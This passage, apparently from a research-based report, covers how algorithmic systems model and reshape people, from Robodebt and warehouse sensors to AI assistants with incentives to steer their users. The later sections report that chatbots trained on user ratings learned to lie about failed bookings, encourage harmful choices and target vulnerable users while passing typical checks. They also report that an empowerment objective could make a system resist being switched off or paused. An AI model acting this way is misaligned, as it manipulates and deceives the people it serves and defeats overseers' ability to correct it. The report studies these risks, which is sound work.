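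Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and they could require an employer to hand over its payroll records. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who often had no records. The department asked them to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If they had lost the payslips or never saw the letter, the department used the average as evidence against them. It could also take the money from their tax refunds or later benefits if they ignored the demand.

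In November 2019 the government conceded in court that an average alone could not prove a debt. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Recipients could appeal, and some won. In March 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging did not prove that a recipient owed anything, and he repeated this in later cases. The department did not challenge these rulings in court, where a defeat would have affected the whole scheme. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Each successful appeal corrected one person's record, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes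 for more than two years.

### Sensors in German warehouses

Workers often have more power than welfare recipients because the employer needs their cooperation. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied a logistics company they call LogisticsCorp, which is headquartered in Germany and has more than 10,000 employees. The company wanted to measure manual work with sensors, some fixed in the building and others worn by employees. Software turned the data into records of walking, bending, lifting and waiting.

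German law requires companies to get approval from the works council, an elected body that represents employees, for technology that can be used to monitor performance. After tests at four sites, the company and its works councils agreed that employees could decline to take part, and that the company would use the data only anonymously and would not measure anyone during breaks. The software could have monitored individuals in real time, but the agreement prevented this.

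Each round of measurement lasted two weeks. The company used the results to shorten walking routes, buy packaging machines where work piled up, and put in new racks where people had to bend or reach too much. Managers also promised not to cut staff. This was refitting, since the company changed the workplace instead of telling people to move faster.

Workers also had power because they could spoil the data. Process engineers said that people who distrusted the measurement left off their sensors, took them down or deliberately worked slowly. Managers therefore tried hard to win workers over, but only partly succeeded. Some workers called themselves "lab rats", and most seem to have accepted the sensors because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders.

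The power to refuse protected workers from individual monitoring, but it ended once the company had its data. Engineers, data scientists and local managers then interpreted the results and chose the improvements without the workers. Krzywdzinski and colleagues worry that detailed data could make companies less interested in workers' ideas. That could hurt the company too, if engineers miss the kind of shortcut that the Chinese phone workers kept to themselves.

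We should also be careful about how much credit to give the works councils. Central management had no specific cost-cutting targets when it started the project, so it might have chosen a fairly mild approach even without them. The evidence comes from 16 interviews, all with managers, engineers and data scientists, and from two days of observation at one site, where the researchers spoke to workers informally. The study has no figures on pay, injuries or the speed of work.

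### Drivers with no one to bargain for them

By contrast, Uber set the rules of its early system in the United States without negotiating them with drivers. In a 2016 study, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark interviewed Uber drivers and followed their discussions online. Drivers could in principle reject any ride, but they had about 15 seconds to decide and couldn't see the passenger's destination, so they lacked the information to choose well. They could also lose access to the app if they turned down too many rides, and Uber could cut fares without their consent.

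Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) suggests similar pressures elsewhere. It reports that some gig workers in its research, which covered the United States and a dozen other countries, accepted unsafe orders because of bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Couriers can delete the app at any time, but those working such hours for so little probably have few better options. Human Rights Watch campaigns for regulation, and its interviews don't show how common the unsafe orders are.

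Uber and LogisticsCorp differ in too many ways for this contrast to isolate the effect of negotiation. For example, Uber used its software to run the business from minute to minute, while LogisticsCorp took measurements for two weeks at a time. The comparison of workplaces that introduced wearable devices is a fairer test because the technology was similar. In that comparison, strong bargaining power was associated with less intense work.

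### What the law requires in Europe and California

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to give people who work through apps some of the protections that LogisticsCorp's employees had. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into their own laws. Its main rules on software are:

- Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while she is off duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025). They may not try to predict whether she will join a union either.
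- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems.
- A person, not a program, must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
- A worker can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that affects her rights, and for a person to review it. The platform has two weeks to reply, as the Romanian news site Financiarul's *Termenul de preluare în lege a regulilor UE pentru curierii și șoferii* explains.

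Under the directive, the law also presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls her work. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a guide for businesses, notes that the platform must then prove otherwise. Unlike in Robodebt, the burden of proof falls on the side that holds the records.

Most governments missed the deadline. By late November, according to Human Rights Watch, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed the necessary laws, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) lists the same three countries, but Simet works for Human Rights Watch, so this is not an independent check. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported on 27 October that no country had fully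 written the directive into national law. Some laws may have passed after that date, or the two sources may use different standards for full implementation.

The delay matters because a directive does not bind private companies by itself. A courier in one of the other 24 countries generally can't sue a platform for breaking the directive until her country has a law implementing it, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can.

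California's law covers less but applies to ordinary employers. The state enacted SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) says the act stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers.

The rules take effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that they apply when an employer relies "primarily" on a system's output. A person must back up the decision with the information behind the output or other evidence, such as witness interviews. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must give the worker written notice, and she can ask for a description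 of the data about her. A broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, as well as independent contractors.

A human reviewer may still leave a bad model unchanged. Suppose a warehouse fires a picker because she keeps missing a standard time of 39.4 seconds, which she could meet only by running. The reviewer can check her scans, correctly confirm that she was slower than the standard and approve the firing. These rules don't clearly require the reviewer to ask whether the standard is reasonable. The European directive goes somewhat further on paper. If a decision turns out to have violated a worker's rights, Article 11 requires the platform to take steps to avoid similar decisions, including changing or abandoning the software where appropriate.

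### Do people use such rights?

It is too early to judge the new laws, but workers have used older ones. Drivers who had lost their Uber accounts sued in Amsterdam under EU data protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions. In 2023 an appeals court found that human involvement in several of the dismissals had been little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain how it had made those decisions. Later that year a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 for not fully complying. The drivers had lost their accounts years earlier, and an organization helped them bring the case.

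In Italy, unions challenged a ranking that decided which Deliveroo riders could book shifts first. A court in Bologna ruled at the end of 2020 that the ranking was discriminatory because it penalized riders for missing a shift even if they were ill or on strike. The objection was to the model itself, not to one rider's score. But Deliveroo had already stopped using the ranking, so the ruling doesn't show that the lawsuit led Deliveroo to drop it.

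These cases and Robodebt suggest that individual appeals correct a model only if someone has to act on the pattern they reveal. In Jharkhand, the state changed its method after many people complained at once, whereas the Australian department could lose tribunal cases one at a time and keep using its method.

To tell whether the European directive works, researchers would need to know how many couriers request a review, how many decisions the reviewers reverse, and whether the platform then changes its software for couriers who never complained. The number of requests isn't enough by itself, because few requests could mean that platforms make good decisions or that couriers fear losing work if they complain.

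## Does an assistant gain by changing the person it models?

The states and firms in the earlier cases wanted something from people, such as taxes or faster deliveries. The developer of an assistant on someone's own phone may only want it to predict accurately what its user will do next. But a person can become easier to predict over time, so a system rewarded for accurate predictions could gain by changing its user, even if nobody involved wants her to change.

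### A commuter who becomes easier to predict

In this invented example, an assistant guesses each morning whether its user will take the train or the bus to work, and prepares the ticket. It scores 1 point for each correct guess. She takes the train 60 percent of the time and the assistant has found no pattern in her choices, so it does best by always guessing the train. That would earn it an average of 60 points over 100 mornings.

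Suppose the assistant spends the first ten mornings steering her toward the train, by putting it at the top of the screen and sending reminders. The reminders annoy her, so the developer deducts 0.05 points each morning. From the eleventh morning on, she takes the train 90 percent of the time out of habit. The expected score is now

$$10\,(0.60-0.05)+90\,(0.90)=5.5+81=86.5$$

Steering doesn't raise the assistant's total until the twelfth morning. After 11 mornings, the assistant has 6.4 points with steering and 6.6 without. After 12, it has 7.3 with steering and 7.2 without. If the developer counted only the first week's points, the assistant would gain nothing from steering.

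Suppose the assistant instead spends those ten mornings asking her how she decided. The questions annoy her as much as the reminders would have. It learns that she usually takes the bus when she has an early meeting, checks her calendar from then on, and guesses right 90 percent of the time. It again scores 86.5. The assistant has refitted its model instead of reshaping her, and she still takes the bus as often as before, but the objective doesn't favor this over steering. If the questions were slightly more annoying and each lowered the score by 0.06 points, steering would score a tenth of a point higher.

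Learning also has a limit that steering doesn't. If she chooses on a whim, asking more questions will never get the assistant past 60 percent, but a new habit would still make her predictable. So steering has its biggest advantage over learning when people's choices follow no pattern.

In this example, the deduction for annoyance is too small to prevent steering. Steering adds 27 points' worth of correct guesses, so the developer would have to deduct more than 2.7 points a morning to prevent it, 54 times the current amount. A deduction that large would also stop the assistant from asking useful questions.

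In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) deliberately rewarded simulated robots for steadying a partner whose strategy kept changing. Their algorithm learns how the partner's strategy responds to the robot's behavior, then gives the robot extra reward when the partner settles on one strategy. The robots did better at their tasks, which included driving and moving objects. The partners were simulated too, so the results are weak evidence about people. Stability can be good for both sides, for example when two drivers meet on a narrow road and one reliably gives way. But the robot gets the same extra reward whether the partner has found a strategy that suits it or has given up on a better one.

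### Fitting the person and moving her

Performative prediction can separate the two ways of improving such a score. Let z be one observation of what a person does, θ the settings of the model, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's error on that observation. As before, D(θ) is the data that people generate once θ is in use. The developer wants to make the average error after deployment as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

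The settings θ appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. If p<sub>θ</sub>(z) is the probability of observing z under D(θ), the product rule from calculus splits the slope of the error into two parts:

$$\nabla\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{fitting}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big]}_{\text{moving}}$$

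The fitting part measures how the error would change if the predictions changed and people stayed as they are. The moving part measures how it would change if people responded to the new model and the predictions stayed the same.

Suppose an assistant predicts how long a delivery driver's stops will take and shows her the prediction. Left alone, she averages 5 minutes. For every minute that the prediction θ falls below 5, she speeds up by half a minute, so her average is 2.5 + 0.5θ. Her stops also vary less when she hurries, with a variance of 0.4θ. The average squared error is then

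$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=(2.5-0.5\,\theta)^2+0.4\,\theta$$

A prediction of 5 minutes matches the driver's average exactly, and the remaining error of 2 comes only from the variation between stops. The fitting part of the slope is zero at this point, but the moving part is 0.4, so a slightly lower prediction would reduce the error by making her more regular. The error is smallest, at 1.84, when the prediction is 4.2 minutes and she averages 4.6. The model with the lowest error therefore predicts too low a figure, because she becomes steadier when she tries to meet it.

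Five minutes is the performatively stable point in this example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes stable models as those that retraining no longer changes. If the assistant starts by predicting 3 minutes and its developer keeps updating the prediction to the driver's latest average, it goes to 4, then 4.5, then 4.75, and approaches 5. The prediction of 4.2 minutes is performatively optimal, meaning that no other model would have a lower error after deployment. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, treat stability and optimality as the field's two main targets.

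Retraining doesn't always settle like this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions that guarantee it will, and one of them is that people respond weakly enough to a change in the model. If the driver sped up by a minute and a half for every minute taken off the prediction, each update would move the prediction further from 5 minutes.

A model can be stable and still have changed the people it describes. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast can come true after people react to it. They showed that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome doesn't jump as the forecast changes. There may be several. Suppose an assistant tells its user each evening how likely she is to exercise the next day, and that a forecast of 20 percent discourages her just enough to come true, while one of 80 percent encourages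 her just enough. She exercises four times as often under the second forecast, but both are equally well calibrated, so the developer has to choose between them on other grounds.

To calculate the moving part, a developer needs to know how people would respond to a model, which can be observed only after deploying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that deploy slightly different models and then compare their errors. Many companies already test versions of a product on real users and keep the one with the best results. They could be moving people in this way even if nobody wrote that into the objective, whereas retraining on old records follows only the fitting part.

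### A recommender that could profit from its users' opinions

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to look for such problems before building a system, by drawing a diagram of what affects what. In its main example, an algorithm uses a model of a user's original opinions to pick posts for her, and scores points when she clicks. The posts may change her opinions, and her clicks depend on both the posts and her changed opinions.

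They define an instrumental control incentive, which is a precise version of what this reference calls an influence incentive. Let U be the system's score and X something in the world, such as the user's opinions. Let U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> be the score if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else stayed the same. The system has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal strategy π*,

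$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid \mathrm{pa}\big]$$

where pa is the information the system has when it decides. In the commuting example, X is the user's habit and d is leaving her alone. With the habit that steering produces, the assistant guesses right 90 percent of the time, and with her old habit it would do so 60 percent of the time. The two sides differ, so the incentive is there.

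Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible, for some choice of numbers, if and only if arrows in the diagram lead from the system's decision to X and from X to the score. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect her clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to control her later opinions. It has no incentive to control her original opinions, because the posts can't affect them. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier version of this work, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain why it matters whether the system can affect X. Under an older definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way of doing so.

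Changing users' opinions could be profitable because emotional users may be easier to predict. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2019 that such an algorithm "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

Everitt and colleagues propose that the developer train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, not for her real ones. Changing her opinions then does not increase the recommender's reward, though choosing posts she would have liked anyway still does.

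This works well in the commuting example. Suppose the developer scores each guess with a fixed model of how the user chose before she had the assistant. Steering now earns 59.5 points over 100 mornings, compared with 60 without steering, because the habit no longer counts and the assistant still loses half a point for the reminders. If the fixed model includes the connection between her choices and early meetings, an assistant that finds out about her meetings can still earn 86.5.

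It also shows two drawbacks of the remedy. If the fixed model records only that she takes the train 60 percent of the time, the assistant earns nothing by asking questions either. If she moves to a street with a bus stop, the assistant will keep earning points for guessing the train until the developer updates the model.

### When the fixed model has learned from people who had already changed

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar, Everitt and colleagues object that the remedy may fail because developers typically train user models on past clicks, and many of those clicks came from people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced.

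Suppose 10 percent of users click on an angry political post if they see it on its own, but 30 percent do so after a week of similar posts. If three-quarters of the company's records come from people who have had such a week, the model will predict a click rate of

$$0.25\times 10\%+0.75\times 30\%=25\%$$

Every user has a 15 percent chance of clicking on a post about gardening. The recommender gets more reward for showing the political post, although a fresh user would be more likely to click on the gardening one. If angry posts had no lasting effect on people, the model would have predicted 10 percent for the political post, and the recommender would have chosen the gardening post.

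The choice of post therefore depends on how posts change people. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of dependence when they identify agents, which they define as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a recommender that stops learning after training is usually not an agent by itself, but the recommender and its training process together can be. They interpret such a system as influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even though the original diagram shows no incentive to do so.

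The first paper partly anticipated this. Everitt and colleagues say that the click model must predict what the original user would do, and suggest training it on posts that people see individually. Carey and colleagues suggest showing only one post to each user. This is a good way to remove the effect of the company's own feed, but the company must collect new data, and the people who provide it may have spent years with other companies' recommendations.

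Kenton and colleagues conclude that developers can trust this kind of diagram only if the rules connecting its variables, other than the system's own strategy, don't depend on each other. In the example, how people react to posts must not affect how the developer calculates the score. Carey and colleagues warn that a system with no incentive to change a person's opinions may still have an incentive to change a proxy closely tied to those opinions, such as how often she opens the app, and could end up showing her the same posts.

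### Whose tastes should count

Using a fixed model of the original user also means assuming that her original tastes are the right standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They argue that common training methods treat people's preferences as fixed, and can therefore reward a system for influencing them in ways people may not want. In their framework, a person's preferences can change over time and in response to what the system does.

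Suppose an assistant recommends books to a woman who likes literary novels. It could keep recommending them, or it could spend two months moving her toward thrillers, which are easier for it to choose well. The numbers below are invented ratings of a month's reading, out of 10.

| | By her original tastes | By the tastes she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Keep recommending literary novels | 6 | 6 |
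| Move her toward thrillers | 3 | 9 |

The assistant should change her tastes if her final tastes count, but not if her original ones do. Adding up the ratings she gives each month would also favor changing her, though it looks like the most neutral option because the developer only records what she says. Over a year, literary novels would score 72, while thrillers would score 3 in each of the first two months and 9 in each of the other ten, for a total of 96.

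One could also judge a change by the tastes she would have developed without the assistant. But nobody can observe these, and they aren't neutral, because friends, advertisers and bestseller lists would have influenced her instead. A very cautious developer could allow a change only if she would approve of it both before and after. This rules out the move to thrillers, but also much good teaching, including teaching chess to the child in MacIntyre's example if the child had no wish to learn at first.

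Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards. They find that each one either can reward influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be very useful, and they suspect that no simple solution exists. Some kinds of influence are still worse than others, and most people would object to an assistant that secretly changed their tastes. The woman might have a clear view about thrillers if someone asked her, but the developer can't learn it from the ratings alone.

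### Why a system may not act on an incentive

These arguments don't show that a real assistant would steer anyone. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behavior imperfectly, and only if the system is capable enough to discover what helps it. To learn to steer its user, the commuting assistant would have to try reminders for ten mornings, and its developer would have to credit it for correct guesses weeks later. If training rewards each guess separately, the assistant gets no credit for the new habit and so has no incentive to produce it.

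The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is either, as Everitt and colleagues point out. An assistant might gain a hundredth of a point by changing someone's opinions, which would barely affect its training. Random variation in the scores could easily hide such a small gain.

An assistant can also change people without any incentive to do so. Their definition deliberately leaves out side effects. For example, an assistant might list the train first only because it departs first, and the user might get into the habit of tapping whatever is at the top. Researchers have to study how assistants behave to find out whether they change people and whether training leads them to do so. Some have begun to do this with language models.

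### Assistants meant to widen a person's options

If no neutral standard exists for what people should want, a developer could try to build an assistant that doesn't need one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a system that neither knows nor guesses a person's actual goals. It has a list of goals she might have, and a model of how she would behave if she had each of them. It then tries to increase her power, which they define as

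$$I=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Here *C<sub>g</sub>* is the modeled chance that she would reach goal *g* if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so two reliable options count for more than two uncertain ones. The logarithm gives power in bits, so someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit, and someone who can reach any of four for certain has 2. A goal out of reach adds nothing.

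Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, partly for symmetry. If a person can bring about any of *k* outcomes at will, her power is log<sub>2</sub> *k*. They argue that if chance picks one of the *k* outcomes whatever she does, her power should be −log<sub>2</sub> *k*, which is true only when ζ equals 2.

Suppose a user might want a train ticket or a bus ticket, but the ticket site is confusing, so she would succeed in buying either one with probability 0.8. Her power is log<sub>2</sub>(2 × 0.8²), or 0.36 bits. If the assistant raises both probabilities to 0.95, her power rises to 0.85 bits, although she has no new option. If there were instead a third kind of ticket, and she would succeed in buying any of the three with probability 0.8, her power would be 0.94 bits.

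The formula doesn't depend on how the assistant raises the probabilities. The assistant could teach her to use the site, or it could hide everything except two large buttons. If she succeeds 95 percent of the time, both methods score 0.85 bits. Hiding the rest of the site counts as a loss only if the developer's list of goals includes something she could have done there.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a safeguard that would help here: the developer could make the assistant assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it stops working before she next needs a ticket. If the assistant taught her, she still has 0.85 bits when it fails, but if it relied on the buttons, she is back to 0.36. A simple probability-weighted average gives channeling 0.80 bits, so teaching now has a small advantage, though this could disappear if teaching takes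 longer.

### How many choices to offer

The formula also leads to a rule about how many options to show. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person usually picks the option she wants but sometimes makes a mistake, and that mistakes become more likely as the menu grows. With *k* options, she picks the right one with probability

$$C=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

where β measures how reliably she chooses. Longer menus give her more possible goals but make each of them less certain. The best length is approximately

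$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With ζ at 2, this gives about 6 options for a person with a β of 2 and about 2 for one with a β of 1. It makes sense to offer fewer options to someone who would get lost among many. The danger is that the assistant has the wrong β.

Suppose the assistant underrates a user whose β is really 2 and shows her two options instead of six. By the formula, she has 0.63 bits of power when she could have had 1.09. The records don't show her choosing among six options, so they contain no direct evidence that she could have managed. The error can therefore go unnoticed, much as the error in the three-minute schedule did once the driver had stopped making longer stops.

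A person with a β of 2 picks the option she wants from a menu of two 88 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a person with a β of 1. The assistant could probably detect this difference by asking the person after 100 choices whether she had got what she wanted. It has to ask because a list of the buttons she pressed doesn't show which ones she pressed by mistake.

The opposite error, overestimating β, leads the assistant to overestimate the person's power. If it shows six options to someone whose β is only 1, she finds the right one just 35 percent of the time. Her power is then −0.43 bits, lower than if she had no choice at all, but the assistant calculates it as 1.09 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, and they consider the model of human behavior especially vulnerable to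 it.

Heitzig and Potham note that if β can vary between situations, the system also has an incentive to prefer those where β is higher. It might suggest that a tired user sleep before making an important decision, which would be good advice. But the model also treats any choice it doesn't predict as a mistake. A user who likes to try things at random would appear to have a low β, and the assistant's score would rise if she stopped.

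### What else the objective might lead to

Several of the proposal's other safeguards deal with mistakes. The system favors the actions its model rates highest but doesn't always choose the top one, because the model may be wrong. It also has a reason to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one of the proposal's examples, a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, and delay slightly reduces the value of getting what she wants. By the proposal's formula, asking her once to confirm raises her chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly.

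Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped those people reach their goals. For example, it might convince each of two suspicious neighbors that the other will cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about others' behavior and what the system's model predicts, which would discourage such lies and give the system a reason to share its model.

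People might also find the system hard to switch off. It would usually prevent its own destruction, because its users would permanently lose its help. Whether it let them pause it would depend on how often it expected them to do so. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system keeps the pause button working only if it expects her to use the button on fewer than about one occasion in 11. Someone who often paused the system could therefore lose the ability to do so.

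The proposal is theoretical. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tried it with people, and they call for independent testing of the whole approach. They also mention a compromise in which the system gradually learns what a person actually wants and gives those goals more weight. That would make the system more useful as an assistant, but it could bring back the problem they set out to avoid. Suppose the person can reach one goal with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.5, and the system weights each goal by how much she wants it. The system's score would then rise if she came to want the easier one.

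## What has been observed in AI assistants and their training?

An incentive to change people doesn't show that any assistant has changed them. The most literal case of fitting people to a model is an experiment without an assistant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare short drives in a computer game and tried to make their answers follow the formula that a learning algorithm assumed.

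### Two ways to judge a drive

To learn from human preferences, a developer shows a person two examples of behavior and records which one she picks. After many picks, an algorithm looks for a reward function, meaning a rule for scoring actions, that would have made those picks likely. It therefore needs a formula that turns scores into picks. The usual one is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

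where *v* is the value the person is assumed to see in each path. Under the partial-return model, *v* is the number of points the path has earned. Under the regret model, *v* is minus the number of points the path has thrown away compared with the best possible play.

In the game, a van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the destination is six moves away and the only coin is three moves in the opposite direction. Path A goes to the coin, and path B makes three moves toward the destination.

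| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 9 | 3 |
| Best possible final score | −2 − 9 + 50 = 39 | −3 − 3 + 50 = 44 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that a person will pick A 73 percent of the time, while the regret model puts the chance below 1 percent. If most people pick B, an algorithm that assumes partial return may wrongly infer that they dislike coins. In most chatbot training, people judge single replies, for which the two models make the same prediction, so the choice between them matters mainly for longer tasks.

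### Showing, training and rewording

The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered toward one of the models. They tried three methods:

- They displayed each path's points or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of these figures and to choose by it, with practice and corrections.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

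The table gives conformance as the percentage of picks that the target model predicts if people make no random errors.

| Method | Target model | People steered / in control group | Control | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Showing the figure | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
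| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Training made people conform more closely to both models, but the effect of the regret training did not carry over to a new game, and the regret question had no clear effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. People in the control groups also already followed the regret model fairly closely, which left less to gain. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to steer people toward a third model moved their answers toward the regret model instead.

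The goal was to learn a better reward function. People trained on partial return followed that model much more closely than the control group did, but surprisingly, the algorithm that assumed partial return learned comparatively poor rewards from their choices. It did well with the choices of people trained on regret, a different model.

This is probably because most pairs compared two paths of three moves. If the algorithm adds 10 points to every move, both paths gain 30 points and the predicted picks stay the same. But a van that earns 9 points for every move, instead of losing 1, will drive around forever. Only pairs in which one path ends early can reveal this mistake, and the researchers suspected they had too few of the right kind. When they added 50 such pairs, with answers calculated from the formula, the learned rewards improved. Their conclusion that every kind of training led to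 better rewards doesn't fit this result. Making people's answers fit the formula more closely removed one source of error, but the answers still lacked information that the questions hadn't collected.

### Did the training change only what people said?

One survey supports the researchers' claim that they changed only how people express preferences. Trained participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule but only 4.2 for the partial-return rule. People who applied the partial-return rule while often disagreeing with it had probably not adopted it as their own view.

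But the trained groups didn't answer the same question as the control group. The researchers asked people trained on partial return which path had the highest "score so far", not which path they preferred. A correct answer to that question doesn't reveal a preference, so some of the rise in conformance may only show that people can answer a factual question.

The researchers also determined what participants in the experiment wanted, by teaching them what coins and destinations were worth. People who rate a chatbot's answers for a living have their own ideas about what makes an answer good, and months of training might change those ideas.

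The results also exclude 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment, who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. In the training experiment, this removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so these groups may have differed in more than their training.

### Language models that learned from simulated users

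Developers can also train a chatbot directly on its users' ratings, which are free to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this training could lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

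Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, in four kinds of conversation:

- Users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence gave good ratings to replies that supported them, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users with strong political opinions got strong agreement, however extreme the opinion.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
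- Users who were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them did.

In the conversations about drugs and politics, the chatbot adapted to what users already wanted, which was a harmful kind of refitting. The case of the undecided users is much closer to reshaping. The chatbot's score rose when they made a different choice, so it had an influence incentive, and training led it to act on that incentive.

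The harm could also be selective. In one test, only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, with background details suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from those details and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked 1,000 typical conversations would find about 20 with vulnerable users, and would see nothing wrong if the sample happened to leave them out. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often showed little change. Adding safety examples to the training data, or using another language model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

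These results show that training on ratings can produce a chatbot that steers its users. They can't show that real people would be steered, because a language model generated both the users' decisions and their ratings. Williams and colleagues call the setup with undecided users unrealistic.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. It had changed several other things in the same update, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. The episode matches only part of the concern, because a chatbot can tell people what they want to hear without changing what they want.

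### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered if they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

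To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the risks to the user's beliefs, values and actions separately, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's belief in a government plot against him would count as a severe risk to his beliefs. Systematically handing over moral judgments to the assistant would be a severe risk to a user's values, and systematically handing over decisions would be a severe risk to a user's actions. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

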